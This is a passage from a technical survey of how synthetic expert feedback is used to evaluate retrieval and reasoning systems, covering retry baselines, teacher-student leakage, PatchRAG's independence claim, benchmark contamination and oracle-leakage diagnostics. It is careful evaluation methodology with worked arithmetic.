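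Two human raters compared the simulated expert comments with real user comments from ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. They judged 55% of the simulated comments helpful, compared with 35% of the real ones, but only 25% typical of a human expert, compared with 30%. ShareGPT users are not necessarily experts, so the comparison mainly shows that GPT-4o with a reference program writes more helpful comments than ordinary users do.

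### A compiler as the expert

In *STACKFEED*, Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues (2024) use the term "expert feedback" for feedback that neither a person nor a language model wrote. Their system edits the documents that a RAG system searches instead of keeping corrections in a separate memory. Formally, they assume an expert who monitors the system, finds the component at fault, and explains why the answer is wrong and what it should be.

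On four of the five datasets in the experiments, the "expert feedback" is the output from compiling and running the system's code. A prompt presents this output to GPT-4 as feedback from "the developer". Two of these datasets use the uncommon programming languages Pony and Ring, and two use altered versions of popular Python libraries, with documentation that describes the originals. The fifth dataset contains questions about news facts that change over time, for which the study has the correct answers, and its formal setup makes written comments optional. The abstract of the conference version, by Kirtania, Gupta and colleagues (2025), still describes the method as based on expert feedback.

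Compiler output's one advantage over everything else in this section is that it is real. Programmers get the same messages in practice, and the messages reliably show whether a program compiles. But compiler output couldn't have shown the maintenance firm that its manual was out of date. Han and colleagues classify compiler and test output as feedback that can help locate a fault but gives no guidance on repairing it, which puts this "expert" below their novice. GPT-4 had to work out the explanation and the repair itself.

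Accuracy on the test problems rose for all five datasets. The largest rise was from 28.9% to 53.8%, on 26 problems with the altered TensorFlow library. The smallest was from 30.8% to 36.8%, on 39 problems in Ring, which is about two more problems solved. These results support the claim that a model can improve documentation by studying error messages, but they don't measure how well it would use an engineer's corrections.

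### What retrying achieves without feedback

When a benchmark allows several attempts and stops at the first correct one, scores rise even if the feedback is useless. Suppose a system has probability *p* of solving a problem on any attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, this is about 0.65, so a system that solves 10% of such problems on its first attempt would solve about 65% within ten attempts, without any feedback. Real attempts are less independent, because a system tends to repeat its mistakes, but the effect is still large. The gain also depends on a checker that can identify the correct answer when it appears. The boiler technician has no such checker, so an assistant that says "twelve months", then "three months", then "six months" hasn't helped him.

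Cupiał and colleagues measured this effect directly. They call the system under test the *student* and the feedback model the *teacher*. Thirteen open-weight models, with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, played both roles in every combination, for 169 pairs. The four task sets were Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), Codeforces (competitive programming), BBEH Linguini (puzzles about the rules of unfamiliar languages) and ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles with a hidden rule). Each student had up to ten attempts. After each wrong answer, the teacher had to identify the most important mistake without revealing the final answer.

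The table shows the rise in accuracy, in percentage points, between the first and tenth attempts under three conditions. In plain retrying, the student sees its previous attempt and a request to revise it. In self-feedback, the same model is both student and teacher. The best-teacher condition uses whichever of the thirteen teachers led to that student's highest final score. The table also includes the average over all 169 student-teacher pairs, which Cupiał and colleagues report separately.

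| Task set | Plain retrying | Self-feedback | Average over all pairs | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 27.2 | 35.1 |
| BBEH Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 23.1 |

On Omni-MATH, students gained 36.9 points with the best teachers and 20.7 points by retrying with no teacher, so the feedback added about 16 points. Across the four task sets, retrying accounts for between 43% and 56% of the gain with the best teacher.

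Even those 16 points somewhat overstate what feedback adds, because the researchers picked the best teacher after seeing the results. The highest of thirteen scores is usually a little above what the same teacher would get if the experiment were repeated. Someone building an evaluation also has to choose a feedback model in advance. Averaging over all pairs avoids this selection, and on average feedback added 8 points on Omni-MATH, 9 on Codeforces, 6 on ARC-AGI-1 and 3 on Linguini.

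On average, self-feedback added only 1.5 to 6 points to the gain from retrying, but individual results varied widely. On Omni-MATH, Qwen3.5-9B gained 53.1 points with its own feedback and 24.6 by retrying, while GPT-OSS-120B gained 6.6 and 14.3. The meaning of self-feedback also varies between studies. In Jiang and colleagues' version, the model had the correct answer while writing the feedback.

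The ARC-AGI-1 comparison is less reliable than the others. On its first attempt, Gemma 4 31B solved 10.5% of the puzzles in the retrying runs but 53.3% in the self-feedback runs. It had not yet received any feedback, so something else must have differed between the runs. Comparing gains instead of final scores reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The gains depended mainly on the student. Differences between students explained about 80% or more of the variation across student-teacher pairs, and differences between teachers explained about 13% or less. But a given student's final accuracy still varied by 9 to 16 points between the best and worst teachers. The strongest available model won't necessarily write the most useful corrections. In roughly 30% to 40% of comparisons between two teachers, the student did better with the one that solved fewer problems by itself.

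PatchRAG's before-and-after test doesn't reward repeated attempts in this way. It needs a different control, to show whether the corrections help because of their content or only because they add text. Shuffling the corrections, as Elgohary and colleagues did with the comments in SPLASH, would provide one.

### What changes when the teacher has the answer

In a further experiment with the four Gemma 4 models, Cupiał and colleagues gave the teachers more information. On Linguini, showing the teachers the correct answer raised the students' accuracy after ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%. A reader given only the second figure would not know that more than half of the successes depended on the teachers having the answer.

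The effect was much smaller elsewhere. On ARC-AGI-1, accuracy after ten attempts rose from 36.2% to 40.8%. The figures for the other two task sets are accuracy averaged over the ten attempts, which gives more credit to early success. On Omni-MATH, this average rose from 0.428 to 0.475 with the final answer and to 0.471 with the full solution. On Codeforces, a reference program raised the average from 0.547 to 0.556.

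Cupiał and colleagues suggest that an answer helps when the teacher couldn't otherwise work out what the correction should be. This fits the results on Linguini, where the thirteen models solved an average of only 3.7% of the puzzles on the first attempt, and on Codeforces, where the teacher already had test results. On Omni-MATH, a full solution was no more useful to the teacher than the answer alone, which is a reason for caution about the errors in *Feedback Friction*.

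"No access" also means different things for different tasks. On ARC-AGI-1, the teacher in the main runs wasn't shown the answer, but it received a report from the checker, which compares the student's grid with the hidden answer. Such a report can show where the two grids differ, which a human reviewer with only the puzzle would not know.

### What a leak audit can miss

A teacher with the answer can raise the student's score by diagnosing the mistake better or by giving the answer away, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. Cupiał and colleagues therefore used a separate language model to check each teacher message, along with the solution and the student's answer, for leaks of confidential information that made the problem trivial. With Gemma 4 26B as the student, the checking model flagged at most 5% of messages from any teacher, and the rate was lowest for teachers without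 the answer.

This is reassuring about blatant leaks, but a rate per message understates the risk per problem. If a student fails nine times and each of the nine messages it receives has an independent 5% chance of leaking the answer, the chance of at least one leak is about 37%. Messages that wouldn't count as leaks individually can also narrow down the answer together, and a judge that reads one message at a time won't detect this.

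The result also depends on what the judge counts as a leak, so the same messages could pass in one study and fail in another. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a study of hints for math problems, the judge counts only the final answer or an equivalent expression, and allows partial setups. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, also counts part of the answer or a key intermediate result. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) goes further and counts hints that narrow the search so much that the learner no longer has to find the key step.

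An ARC-AGI-1 exchange that Cupiał and colleagues print shows how much these definitions differ. The correct grid consists of four copies of a shape arranged in a cross. The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, tells the student exactly how to rotate each copy, and the student then draws the grid correctly. The teacher's message states the whole rule that the puzzle asks the student to discover, but not the final grid.

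The audit covered only Omni-MATH and Linguini, but a teacher that isn't given the answer can still solve the problem and give the solution away. On Codeforces, Llama-3.2-1B gained 1 point by retrying and 20.1 points with GPT-OSS-120B as its teacher. GPT-OSS-120B solved about 68% of these problems on its first attempt. Its messages to the small model were not audited, so it is unclear whether the small model benefited from good diagnosis or copied a solution that the teacher described in detail.

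Searching hints for the final answer is easier to reproduce than asking a model whether they reveal it, but it finds only hints that state the answer literally. In *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025), such a search found the answer in up to about 8% of the smaller tutor model's hints and 2% of the larger one's, despite instructions not to reveal it. Some of these matches were false alarms.

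All these definitions leave out what the real expert would have said, which is important for expert corrections. The safety engineer's message, for example, legitimately contains the answer, "six months". Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues (2026) give a more suitable definition in *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data*, which studies simulated users who answer a system's questions. They define *oracle leakage* as information that the simulated user reveals beyond what a real one would, and measure it by the extra success it makes possible. They also warn that a language-model judge adds another component that nobody has reason to trust, and propose diagnostics that work without one.

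### Choosing what the feedback model sees

A builder can list what the person represented by the corrections would have in front of them. The safety engineer would have the technician's question, the assistant's answer and the 2024 bulletin, but not the benchmark's label. A technician who merely suspects that twelve months is too long would have only the question and the answer. A teacher marking homework would have the worked solution, so the design of *Feedback Friction* suits that case.

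Withholding information from a model is safer than telling the model to ignore it. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer surveys as people who knew little or nothing about the items they were rating. The models' own knowledge still affected the ratings, even when the prompt stated that the person was ignorant of the items. A feedback model that is given the label and told to act like an unsure technician is likely to have the same problem.

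The builder should then run the same feedback model without the evidence or answer and report that score beside the main one. The difference estimates how much the extra access contributed. A plain retry, or a set of unrelated corrections for a system like PatchRAG, shows how much the system would have improved without useful feedback. Cupiał and colleagues treat their runs with the answer as upper bounds, which is also sensible for a condition where the feedback model knows more than the intended expert.

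A no-access condition removes only what the researcher supplied. GPT-4 may still know the answer to a trivia question from its training, even without the evidence passage. The organisers of a shared task on simulated specialist models had the same problem, and *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) says it is impossible to separate a model's language ability completely from its knowledge. Their more robust remedy was to remove the questions that the base model already answered correctly without documents. An evaluation of corrections could do the same with its feedback model, though the remaining questions would be harder than average. Few questions about the firm's own boilers would be removed, because the model has probably never seen the bulletin that gives the interval.

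## What "independent of the ground-truth labels" can mean

In an appendix to the PatchRAG paper, Bang and colleagues claim that GPT-4's answers are "independent of the ground-truth labels used for final evaluation". From this they conclude that putting these answers in the prompt is not data leakage, and that the test measures more than "trivial answer copying". Data leakage here means that information about a test's answers reaches the system by a route that would not exist in real use.

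"Independent" could mean at least three things in this argument:

- *Procedural independence*: nobody showed the label to the model that wrote the answer.
- *Statistical independence*: knowing the answer does not help anyone predict the label.
- *Error independence*: mistakes in the answers have no connection with mistakes in the labels.

The recipe gives procedural independence, because GPT-4 never received the labels. The conclusion about leakage needs something closer to statistical independence, which the recipe doesn't give.

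### How an unseen label can still match

Suppose an annotator reads the boiler question and the 2024 bulletin, and records "six months" as the label. GPT-4 writes its correction from the same bulletin and also gives "six months". Neither had access to the other's answer, but anyone who knows one answer can predict the other.

Call the question Q, the evidence passage C, the label L and GPT-4's answer A. A and L are *conditionally independent* given Q and C if learning the label would not help someone who already has the question and passage predict the answer. A and L can be conditionally independent and still agree almost always. Suppose that annotators who have the bulletin write "six months" 98% of the time and "every six months" the other 2%. GPT-4 writes them 97% and 3% of the time, and neither choice influences the other. The chance that the two strings are identical is 0.98 × 0.97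 + 0.02 × 0.03, or about 95%.

Natural Questions fits this description well. In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) explain that each annotator received a Google query and a Wikipedia page, marked the paragraph or table that contained the answer, and then marked a short answer inside it. They treat the result as a random draw that depends on the question and the document, where the randomness comes from which annotator gets the item and how that person behaves. GPT-4 is in effect another annotator working from much the same material.

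Trivia enthusiasts wrote the questions and answers in TriviaQA, and Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) then gathered the evidence documents separately. In TensorFlow's default version of the dataset, every document for a question contains the answer string. A model that answers from one of those documents uses text selected with the help of the label, even if the label is never in its input.

### The limit that the passage sets

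Information theory gives a precise limit on what A can reveal about L. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits: one bit for a fair coin, two bits for four equally likely options. In the lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025), the mutual information I(X; Y) is H(X) − H(X|Y), the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. I(A; L | Q) is the same quantity for someone who already has the question. If A and L are conditionally independent given Q and C, then

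I(A; L | Q) ≤ I(C; L | Q)

In words, once you have the question, GPT-4's answer can tell you no more about the label than the evidence passage can. This is a version of the *data processing inequality*, and the proof is short. The information that A and C jointly give about L splits up in two ways:

I(A, C; L | Q) = I(C; L | Q) + I(A; L | Q, C)

I(A, C; L | Q) = I(A; L | Q) + I(C; L | Q, A)

Conditional independence makes the last term of the first line zero, so the joint information equals I(C; L | Q). The last term of the second line can't be negative, so I(A; L | Q) can't exceed the joint information. Conditional independence is symmetric, so the proof works whether the annotator took the label from the passage, as in Natural Questions, or the passage was selected partly using the label.

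This limit is a weak defence because it is usually very high. Suppose someone who has only the boiler question thinks 3, 6, 12 and 24 months are equally likely, which is two bits of uncertainty. The bulletin removes both bits, and so does the answer "six months". The answer therefore provides two bits about the label to someone who has only the question, but none to someone who has also read and understood the bulletin. Benchmarks mark a passage as gold because it contains the answer, so I(C; L | Q) will often be close to its maximum.

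The inequality also assumes a reader who can extract all the information in the passage. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an encrypted message, which holds as much Shannon information as the plain text but is useless to a reader with limited computing power. They define usable information by how much it can improve the predictions of a given class of predictors, and show that processing can increase it. GPT-4 may similarly increase usable information when it reduces a long passage to a two-word answer for Llama-3 8B. The answer adds no Shannon information to the passage, but it could raise the score.

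### How memorisation breaks the assumption

The inequality fails if the label can influence GPT-4's answer other than through the passage, most obviously through training data. Public benchmarks are on the web along with their labels, and a feedback model that had memorised one could repeat a label that the passage doesn't support. Suppose a benchmark wrongly gave "twelve months" as the label for the boiler question, with the 2024 bulletin as the gold passage. A model working from the bulletin would write "six months", but one that had memorised the benchmark might write "twelve months". Its developers could still truthfully say that nobody had shown it the label during the experiment.

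There is some evidence that GPT-4 memorised benchmarks of this type. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) describes prompting the model to regenerate known questions. For SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, GPT-4 produced a 99% match 17% of the time. For official US medical licensing questions, it never reached a 50% match. The SQuAD result concerns questions rather than labels, and the PatchRAG study didn't use that benchmark. The researchers also stress that a model's failure to regenerate text doesn't prove it wasn't trained on that text.

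Filtering the training data doesn't guarantee independence from the ground-truth labels. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for *semantic duplicates*, which are worded differently from a test item but teach a model how to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

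General knowledge can have the same statistical effect as a memorised benchmark. For *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long case files, the researchers first put all 1,604 questions to three models without the files. They dropped the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of the models answered correctly. HotpotQA leaves plenty of room for general knowledge, since Bang and colleagues mention that several of its examples lack key paragraphs. If GPT-4 fills such a gap with something it knows, its answer will agree with the label more often than the passage can explain, because both tend to be true. A real expert also knows things that aren't in the document, so this kind of agreement doesn't prove memorisation. GPT-4 repeating odd or wrong labels would be much better evidence of memorisation.

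### When the answer and the label share a mistake

If the annotator and GPT-4 both relied on the 2019 manual, the label and the correction would both be "twelve months". An assistant that adopted the correction would score 1, even though the boiler would go too long without an inspection. Agreement with the label is evidence that a correction is true only to the extent that the annotator and GPT-4 don't make the same mistakes.

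Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study a simple case in which two models judge the same false claims. If the models wrongly accept claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The same arithmetic applies to a feedback model and a set of labels. Suppose GPT-4's answers are wrong 10% of the time and the labels 5%. With uncorrelated errors, both are wrong on 0.5% of questions. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 2.5%, and the most it could be is 5%. (With free-text answers these figures are upper limits on *identical* mistakes, since two wrong answers can differ.)

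Bang and colleagues don't report this correlation. It is unlikely to be zero, because a misleading passage can fool both an annotator and a model. The risk of shared errors is greater where a language model also wrote the labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. Using a feedback model from a different developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from the models' internal activations and found that pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations,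 the rate of shared errors rose slightly.

### Why a correction should depend on the truth

Complete statistical independence would be a bad goal even if a researcher could reach it. If the four inspection intervals are equally common among the labels, an answer that is independent of the label matches it a quarter of the time, which is no better than guessing. The engineer's answer of "six months" is as statistically dependent on the label as GPT-4's answer, because she knows the fact that the label is supposed to record.

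It is more useful to ask whether the synthetic correction gives the system more information than a real expert's earlier correction would have, which is the concern behind oracle leakage. The engineer corrects an answer to a question someone has already asked, without knowing what a colleague will ask next week. GPT-4 writes its correction from the test question itself, so the correction draws on information the engineer wouldn't have.

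Whether this gives the system an unfair advantage depends on what the expert would have written. GPT-4's pair adds no information for that question if the engineer would have written "six months" and attached the bulletin, but it adds a lot if she would have written only "that manual is out of date".

### How much of the gain could be copying

A simple model shows how far copying alone could account for PatchRAG's results. Let b be the system's accuracy before the corrections, m the match rate (the share of supplied answers that agree with the label under the benchmark's scoring rule), and u the share of questions on which the system adopts the supplied answer. On those questions its accuracy becomes m, and on the rest it stays at b:

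accuracy after = u·m + (1 − u)·b

gain = u(m − b)

The model depends on three assumptions. The first is that the system is no more likely to adopt a good answer than a bad one. The second is that it is no more likely to adopt an answer to a question it previously got wrong than to one it got right. The third is that the corrections have no effect on questions where it doesn't adopt the answer.

PatchRAG rose from 36.2% to 49.8% on Natural Questions, so b = 0.362 and the gain is 0.136. The table shows how much copying would produce that gain at different match rates.

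| Match rate m | Share of questions copied, u |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0.21 |

If half of GPT-4's answers match the labels, the system would have to copy nearly all of them to produce the gain. If 70% match, copying on 40% of questions is enough, or on 19% if the system copied only where it had been wrong before. The paper doesn't report the match rate, so we can't tell from the gain alone whether the system copied answers or learned more broadly.

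It is hard to guess m from outside. Kwiatkowski and colleagues put the human upper bound for short answers on Natural Questions at 79% precision and 72% recall, so even careful people reading the same page often mark different answers. m also depends on how many answers the scoring rule accepts. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) reports an average of 1.2 accepted answers per question in Natural Questions and 13.7 in TriviaQA, so equally good corrections would tend to match more often on TriviaQA.

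Lewis and colleagues also built a system that answers only by copying. It finds the most similar question in the training data and returns the stored answer, without reading any documents. On test questions that had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training data, it scored 69.4% on Natural Questions and 81.5% on TriviaQA. It scored zero when the answer appeared nowhere in the training data. Those paraphrases were easy, since 81 of the 100 they inspected differed from the test question by only a word or two. Still, PatchRAG's memory contains a paraphrase of every test question, and copying alone might be enough to reach its scores of 49.8% and 83.9%.

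Other results in the PatchRAG paper suggest that copying isn't the whole story, at least on Natural Questions:

| What PatchRAG receives | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Background pairs only | 36.2 |
| Expert pairs used for the search, no pairs in the prompt | 45.6 |
| Expert pairs with answers, gold passage replaced by the top search result | 49.2 |
| Expert pairs with answers and gold passages | 49.8 |
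| Expert pairs with blank answers and the top search result | 33.2 |

The system can get most of the gain from better passages alone, and nearly all of it from GPT-4's answers without the gold passages. With neither, the gain disappears. The blank answers may also have confused the model, which would explain a score below the starting point. Better passages help even where the system copies nothing, so the copying model's third assumption is false for this benchmark. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, most of the gain came only once the pairs were in the prompt, so copying could explain much more of it.

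Bang and colleagues also replaced some of the answers with wrong ones, and the results are evidence against indiscriminate copying. With 75% of the answers corrupted and no gold passages, the Natural Questions score fell from 49.2% to 37.2%. The copying model predicts a larger fall, to about 29% at m = 0.7 and to about 34% even at m = 1. The system seems to follow wrong answers less readily than right ones, perhaps because the passages contradict them. But Bang and colleagues don't describe how they corrupted the answers, and an absurd answer is easier to reject than a plausible one like "twelve months".

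### The answers marked "G.T."

Bang and colleagues include the unflawed condition in their table of results for flawed feedback, for comparison. They mark its answers "G.T.", the usual abbreviation for ground truth, and its scores are exactly the main results. If "G.T." is meant literally, the memory in the main experiment held the benchmarks' own labels, which contradicts the appendix.

"G.T." is probably a loose name for GPT-4's uncorrupted answers. The appendix describes in some detail how GPT-4 produced the answers, and the evidence column uses the same abbreviation, where it is accurate because the gold passages come from the benchmarks. But the paper doesn't define "G.T.", and the scores are compatible with either reading. If the stored answers were the labels, m would be 1, and copying on 21% of Natural Questions would produce the whole gain. Publishing the pairs, or only the match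 rate, would show which reading is correct.

### What the no-leakage argument establishes

Bang and colleagues have a reasonable case on one point, because the system has to recognise that two differently worded questions mean the same thing. The memory holds only paraphrases of the test questions, which they describe as sharing few words with the originals. Their results show that this matching isn't trivial. When they replaced the embedding model with BM25, a standard keyword search, the expert pairs raised the average score by only 1.3 points, compared with 9.7 with bge-m3 and 9.6 with DPR, another embedding model. If the paraphrases had been near-copies, a keyword search should have found them easily.

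Contamination researchers would not accept different wording as proof that a test is clean, though. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases can still point a model to the right answer after the exact questions are removed. Each expert pair in PatchRAG's memory would count as a semantic duplicate under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition. Such duplicates would make a test score misleading if they were in a model's training data, but the experiment is about their use in a feedback memory, where a stored correction is supposed to help with the next version of the same question.

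For the same reason, copying is not a fault in PatchRAG. The engineer would be happy if the assistant found her message and repeated "six months". The experiment shows that when PatchRAG has been given a correction for a question, it can often find and use that correction even if the question is worded differently. Finding the right pair can be difficult even when taking the answer from it is easy. But the fact that GPT-4 hadn't seen the labels doesn't show that the score reflects something other than answer copying.

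## Testing whether synthetic corrections give away the answer

The method for generating the pairs can't rule out answer copying, so an evaluator has to test for it. The quickest tests compare the stored pairs with the benchmark, and the slower ones need new runs of the system. Since the safety engineer's message also contains the answer, a synthetic correction gives away too much only if it helps more than her message would have.

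### Match rate and word overlap

To find the match rate, the evaluator runs the benchmark's scoring program on the stored answers, as if the system under test had written them. The evaluator can interpret this rate by comparing it with how often the feedback model matches the labels without the evidence passages, and how often a specialist matches them with the passages. For example, it would be unremarkable if GPT-4 matched 75% of the labels with the passages and 40% without them, and the specialist matched 70%. If GPT-4 matched 95%, or did nearly as well without the passages as with them, the labels might have been in its training data. The evaluator should then check whether GPT-4 also repeats labels that are wrong or oddly worded.

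An excellent expert would also achieve a high match rate, and the rate doesn't show whether the system used the answers. The copying model can turn the match rate into an estimate of how much it did, but only under strong assumptions. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* checked more directly, by counting how many of the *helpful* hints contained the answer. For most languages the share was close to zero, so leaked answers couldn't explain much of the improvement. With stored pairs, the evaluator would take the questions that the system got right only after the corrections and count how many had a stored answer that matched the label. If this share is 99% when the overall match rate is 75%, nearly all the gain came on questions where copying the stored answer was enough.

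Word overlap is just as easy to compute. One measure divides the number of words that two questions share by the number of different words in the two combined. "How often do we test the relief valve on a type B boiler?" and "What's the inspection interval for safety valves on type B units?" share "the", "on", "type" and "B", out of 20 different words, so their overlap is 0.2. A high average overlap would mean the stored questions are near-copies of the test questions.

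Filters for training data usually look for longer shared runs of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a filter that looks for eight-token runs from a benchmark question and gives rare runs more weight. The two boiler questions share no run longer than "type B", so the filter would miss the pair. The report warns that paraphrased or translated items will get through. But the filter also scores each benchmark item's question, answer and passage separately. This would suit stored pairs, where the question may be new while the answer and passage are identical to the benchmark's.

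Bang and colleagues do not report how much their paraphrases overlap with the test questions. The small gain with BM25, the keyword search, suggests that the overlap is low. The table gives the scores for each benchmark.

| Search method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.0 → 27.0 | 75.6 → 77.8 | 30.1 → 30.8 | 1.3 |
| DPR | 36.9 → 50.0 | 74.7 → 81.6 | 43.8 → 52.7 | 9.6 |
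| bge-m3 | 36.2 → 49.8 | 76.8 → 83.9 | 44.8 → 53.2 | 9.7 |

Keyword search can work well on near-copies. Lewis and colleagues used TF-IDF, another keyword method, to find the training question most similar to each test question, and returned its answer. They scored 56.8% on the Natural Questions items that had a duplicate in the training data, and 68.8% on those in TriviaQA.

BM25's small gain may reflect how its scores were combined, as well as poor keyword matching. PatchRAG's search formula adds two cosine similarities, which have a fixed range. BM25 scores have no fixed range, and the paper doesn't explain how it fitted them into the formula. If long passages received much higher scores than short questions, the passages would have mostly determined the search results. Counting how often each method put the right pair among the five in the prompt would be a cleaner test than comparing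 final scores.

Neither word overlap nor BM25 can detect a pair that shares the test question's meaning but not its words. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several standard filters on semantic duplicates they had found in training data. Together, the filters removed only 10.9% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% of those for MBPP. They had found the duplicates by searching with embeddings and then using a language model to judge the closest matches. That procedure should flag every expert pair in PatchRAG's memory, however few words it shares with the test question.

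### Changing the stored answers

The next step is to alter the answers in memory and measure how the score changes. Bang and colleagues did this to test robustness, but their results also show how much PatchRAG relies on the answer string. In every row of the table except the first, the expert pairs use the top search result as their passage instead of the gold passage.

| Answers in the expert pairs | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
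|---|---|---|---|
| No expert pairs yet | 36.2 | 76.8 | 44.8 |
| Clean | 49.2 | 81.6 | 52.5 |
| 25% wrong | 48.7 | 81.0 | 49.9 |
| 50% wrong | 44.1 | 78.0 | 42.6 |
| 75% wrong | 37.2 | 74.8 | 32.5 |
| Blank | 33.2 | 77.2 | 37.1 |
| Vague (a long explanation that only implies the answer) | 34.7 | 77.5 | 39.8 |
| Conflicting (a right and a wrong answer stored together) | 43.9 | 78.2 | 42.4 |

PatchRAG's search ignores the stored answers, so blanking them shouldn't change which pairs it finds. The difference between the clean and blank rows should therefore come entirely from the answer text in the prompt. Blanking the answers lowers the scores by 16.0 points on Natural Questions, 4.4 on TriviaQA and 15.4 on HotpotQA. The clean pairs had raised them by only 13.0, 4.8 and 7.7 points, so with blank answers the system keeps a 0.4-point gain on TriviaQA and does worse on the other two benchmarks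 than before the corrections.

That last result is a reason not to read the 16 points as the exact value of the answers, since pairs with no answer were harmful rather than just useless. For these pairs, PatchRAG's template prints "Answer:" with nothing after it, which may encourage the model to leave its own answer empty. The blank pairs also take some of the five places in the prompt that complete background pairs would otherwise have filled. Using the expert pairs only for the search, and not in the prompt, would avoid both problems. Bang and colleagues ran that version with gold passages, scoring 45.6 on Natural Questions, but did not run it with the top search results, so the fair comparison for the blank row is missing. Masking answers, as Jiang and colleagues did in their written feedback, would have the same drawback with question-answer pairs, because little is left of a pair without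 its answer.

The vague pairs contain the answer, yet they scored at most 2.7 points more than the blank ones. PatchRAG apparently needs a short, explicit string. But some of the loss may come from the scoring, because a model given long answers in its prompt may write long answers itself, and these fail exact match even when they are right.

With conflicting pairs, the model scored within 0.2 points of the condition with 50% wrong answers on all three benchmarks. It would score about the same if it chose between the right and wrong answers at random, even though it had passages that might have shown which answer was right.

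Copying alone does not explain the rows with wrong answers as easily. If the answer to each question depended only on its own stored pair, making another randomly chosen 25% of the stored answers wrong should lower the score by the same number of points each time. On Natural Questions, the three steps lowered it by 0.5, 4.6 and 6.9 points, and the other two benchmarks show a similar pattern. Perhaps the model is less likely to adopt a wrong answer when the other pairs in the prompt look correct. An evaluator could learn more by planting a specific wrong answer, such as "nine months", and counting how often the system repeats it.

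To show that a synthetic correction helps too much, an evaluator has to compare it with what a real expert would have written. The assistant's heavy reliance on the stored answer doesn't prove a leak, because the assistant would also fail if someone deleted "six months" from the engineer's message.

### Comparing a simulated expert with a perfect one

Ghoroghchian and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal definition. In their setting, a user makes an incomplete database request, such as "list the top earners", which leaves open how many people to list and what counts as earnings. The system asks questions to fill in the missing details, and a simulated user, the *oracle*, answers them. The system then writes an SQL query, and a trusted program, the *verifier*, runs the query and checks whether it is right.

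Let π be the system's *asking policy*, meaning its way of choosing questions. J(π; O) is its success rate with the simulated user O, and J(π; O\*) is its success rate with O\*, a perfect user who reveals exactly what a real one should. The part of the system that writes the SQL stays the same. Oracle leakage is the difference:

leakage = J(π; O) − J(π; O\*)

If the system succeeds on 60% of tasks with the simulated user and 52% with the perfect one, leakage is 8 percentage points. Leakage can also be negative if the simulated user is less helpful than a real one. The 60% score alone would not reveal either problem.

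The perfect user doesn't exist, and having people answer every question from every system would be expensive. The researchers therefore split the simulated user into two parts. A *matcher* decides which missing details a question is about, and a *responder* writes the reply. For each task they also store the correct value of every missing detail, and use a fixed program that looks up these values as a stand-in for the perfect user. The diagnostics then need no language model as judge, unlike Cupiał and colleagues' leak audit. There are three kinds:

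- *Replacing the responder.* The researchers run the system with the simulated user, then again with the same matcher but with the stored values as replies. If success is higher in the first run, the responder is revealing too much.
- *Randomising the task specification.* The system sees a request about a different database, while the simulated user keeps the original task. The system's questions should now be irrelevant, so the matcher should rarely credit them with finding a missing detail.
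- *Extreme asking policies.* One policy asks about every missing detail and requests the exact SQL as well. Its success with the simulated user should be no higher than with the stand-in. The other policy only alternates "Could you clarify what you want?" with "Please elaborate", and should earn no credit.

The main theorem says when the first two diagnostics are good estimates of leakage. Write M and R for the simulated user's matcher and responder, and M\* and R\* for the perfect ones. Leakage then has two parts:

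leakage = [J(π; M, R) − J(π; M, R\*)] + [J(π; M, R\*) − J(π; M\*, R\*)]

The first bracket is the responder diagnostic. The second is the effect of the matcher's mistakes, which is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of conversations with and without those mistakes (the largest difference in any event's probability). If this distance is 0.03, the diagnostic is within 3 percentage points of the true leakage. If the matcher makes no mistakes, the diagnostic equals the true leakage.

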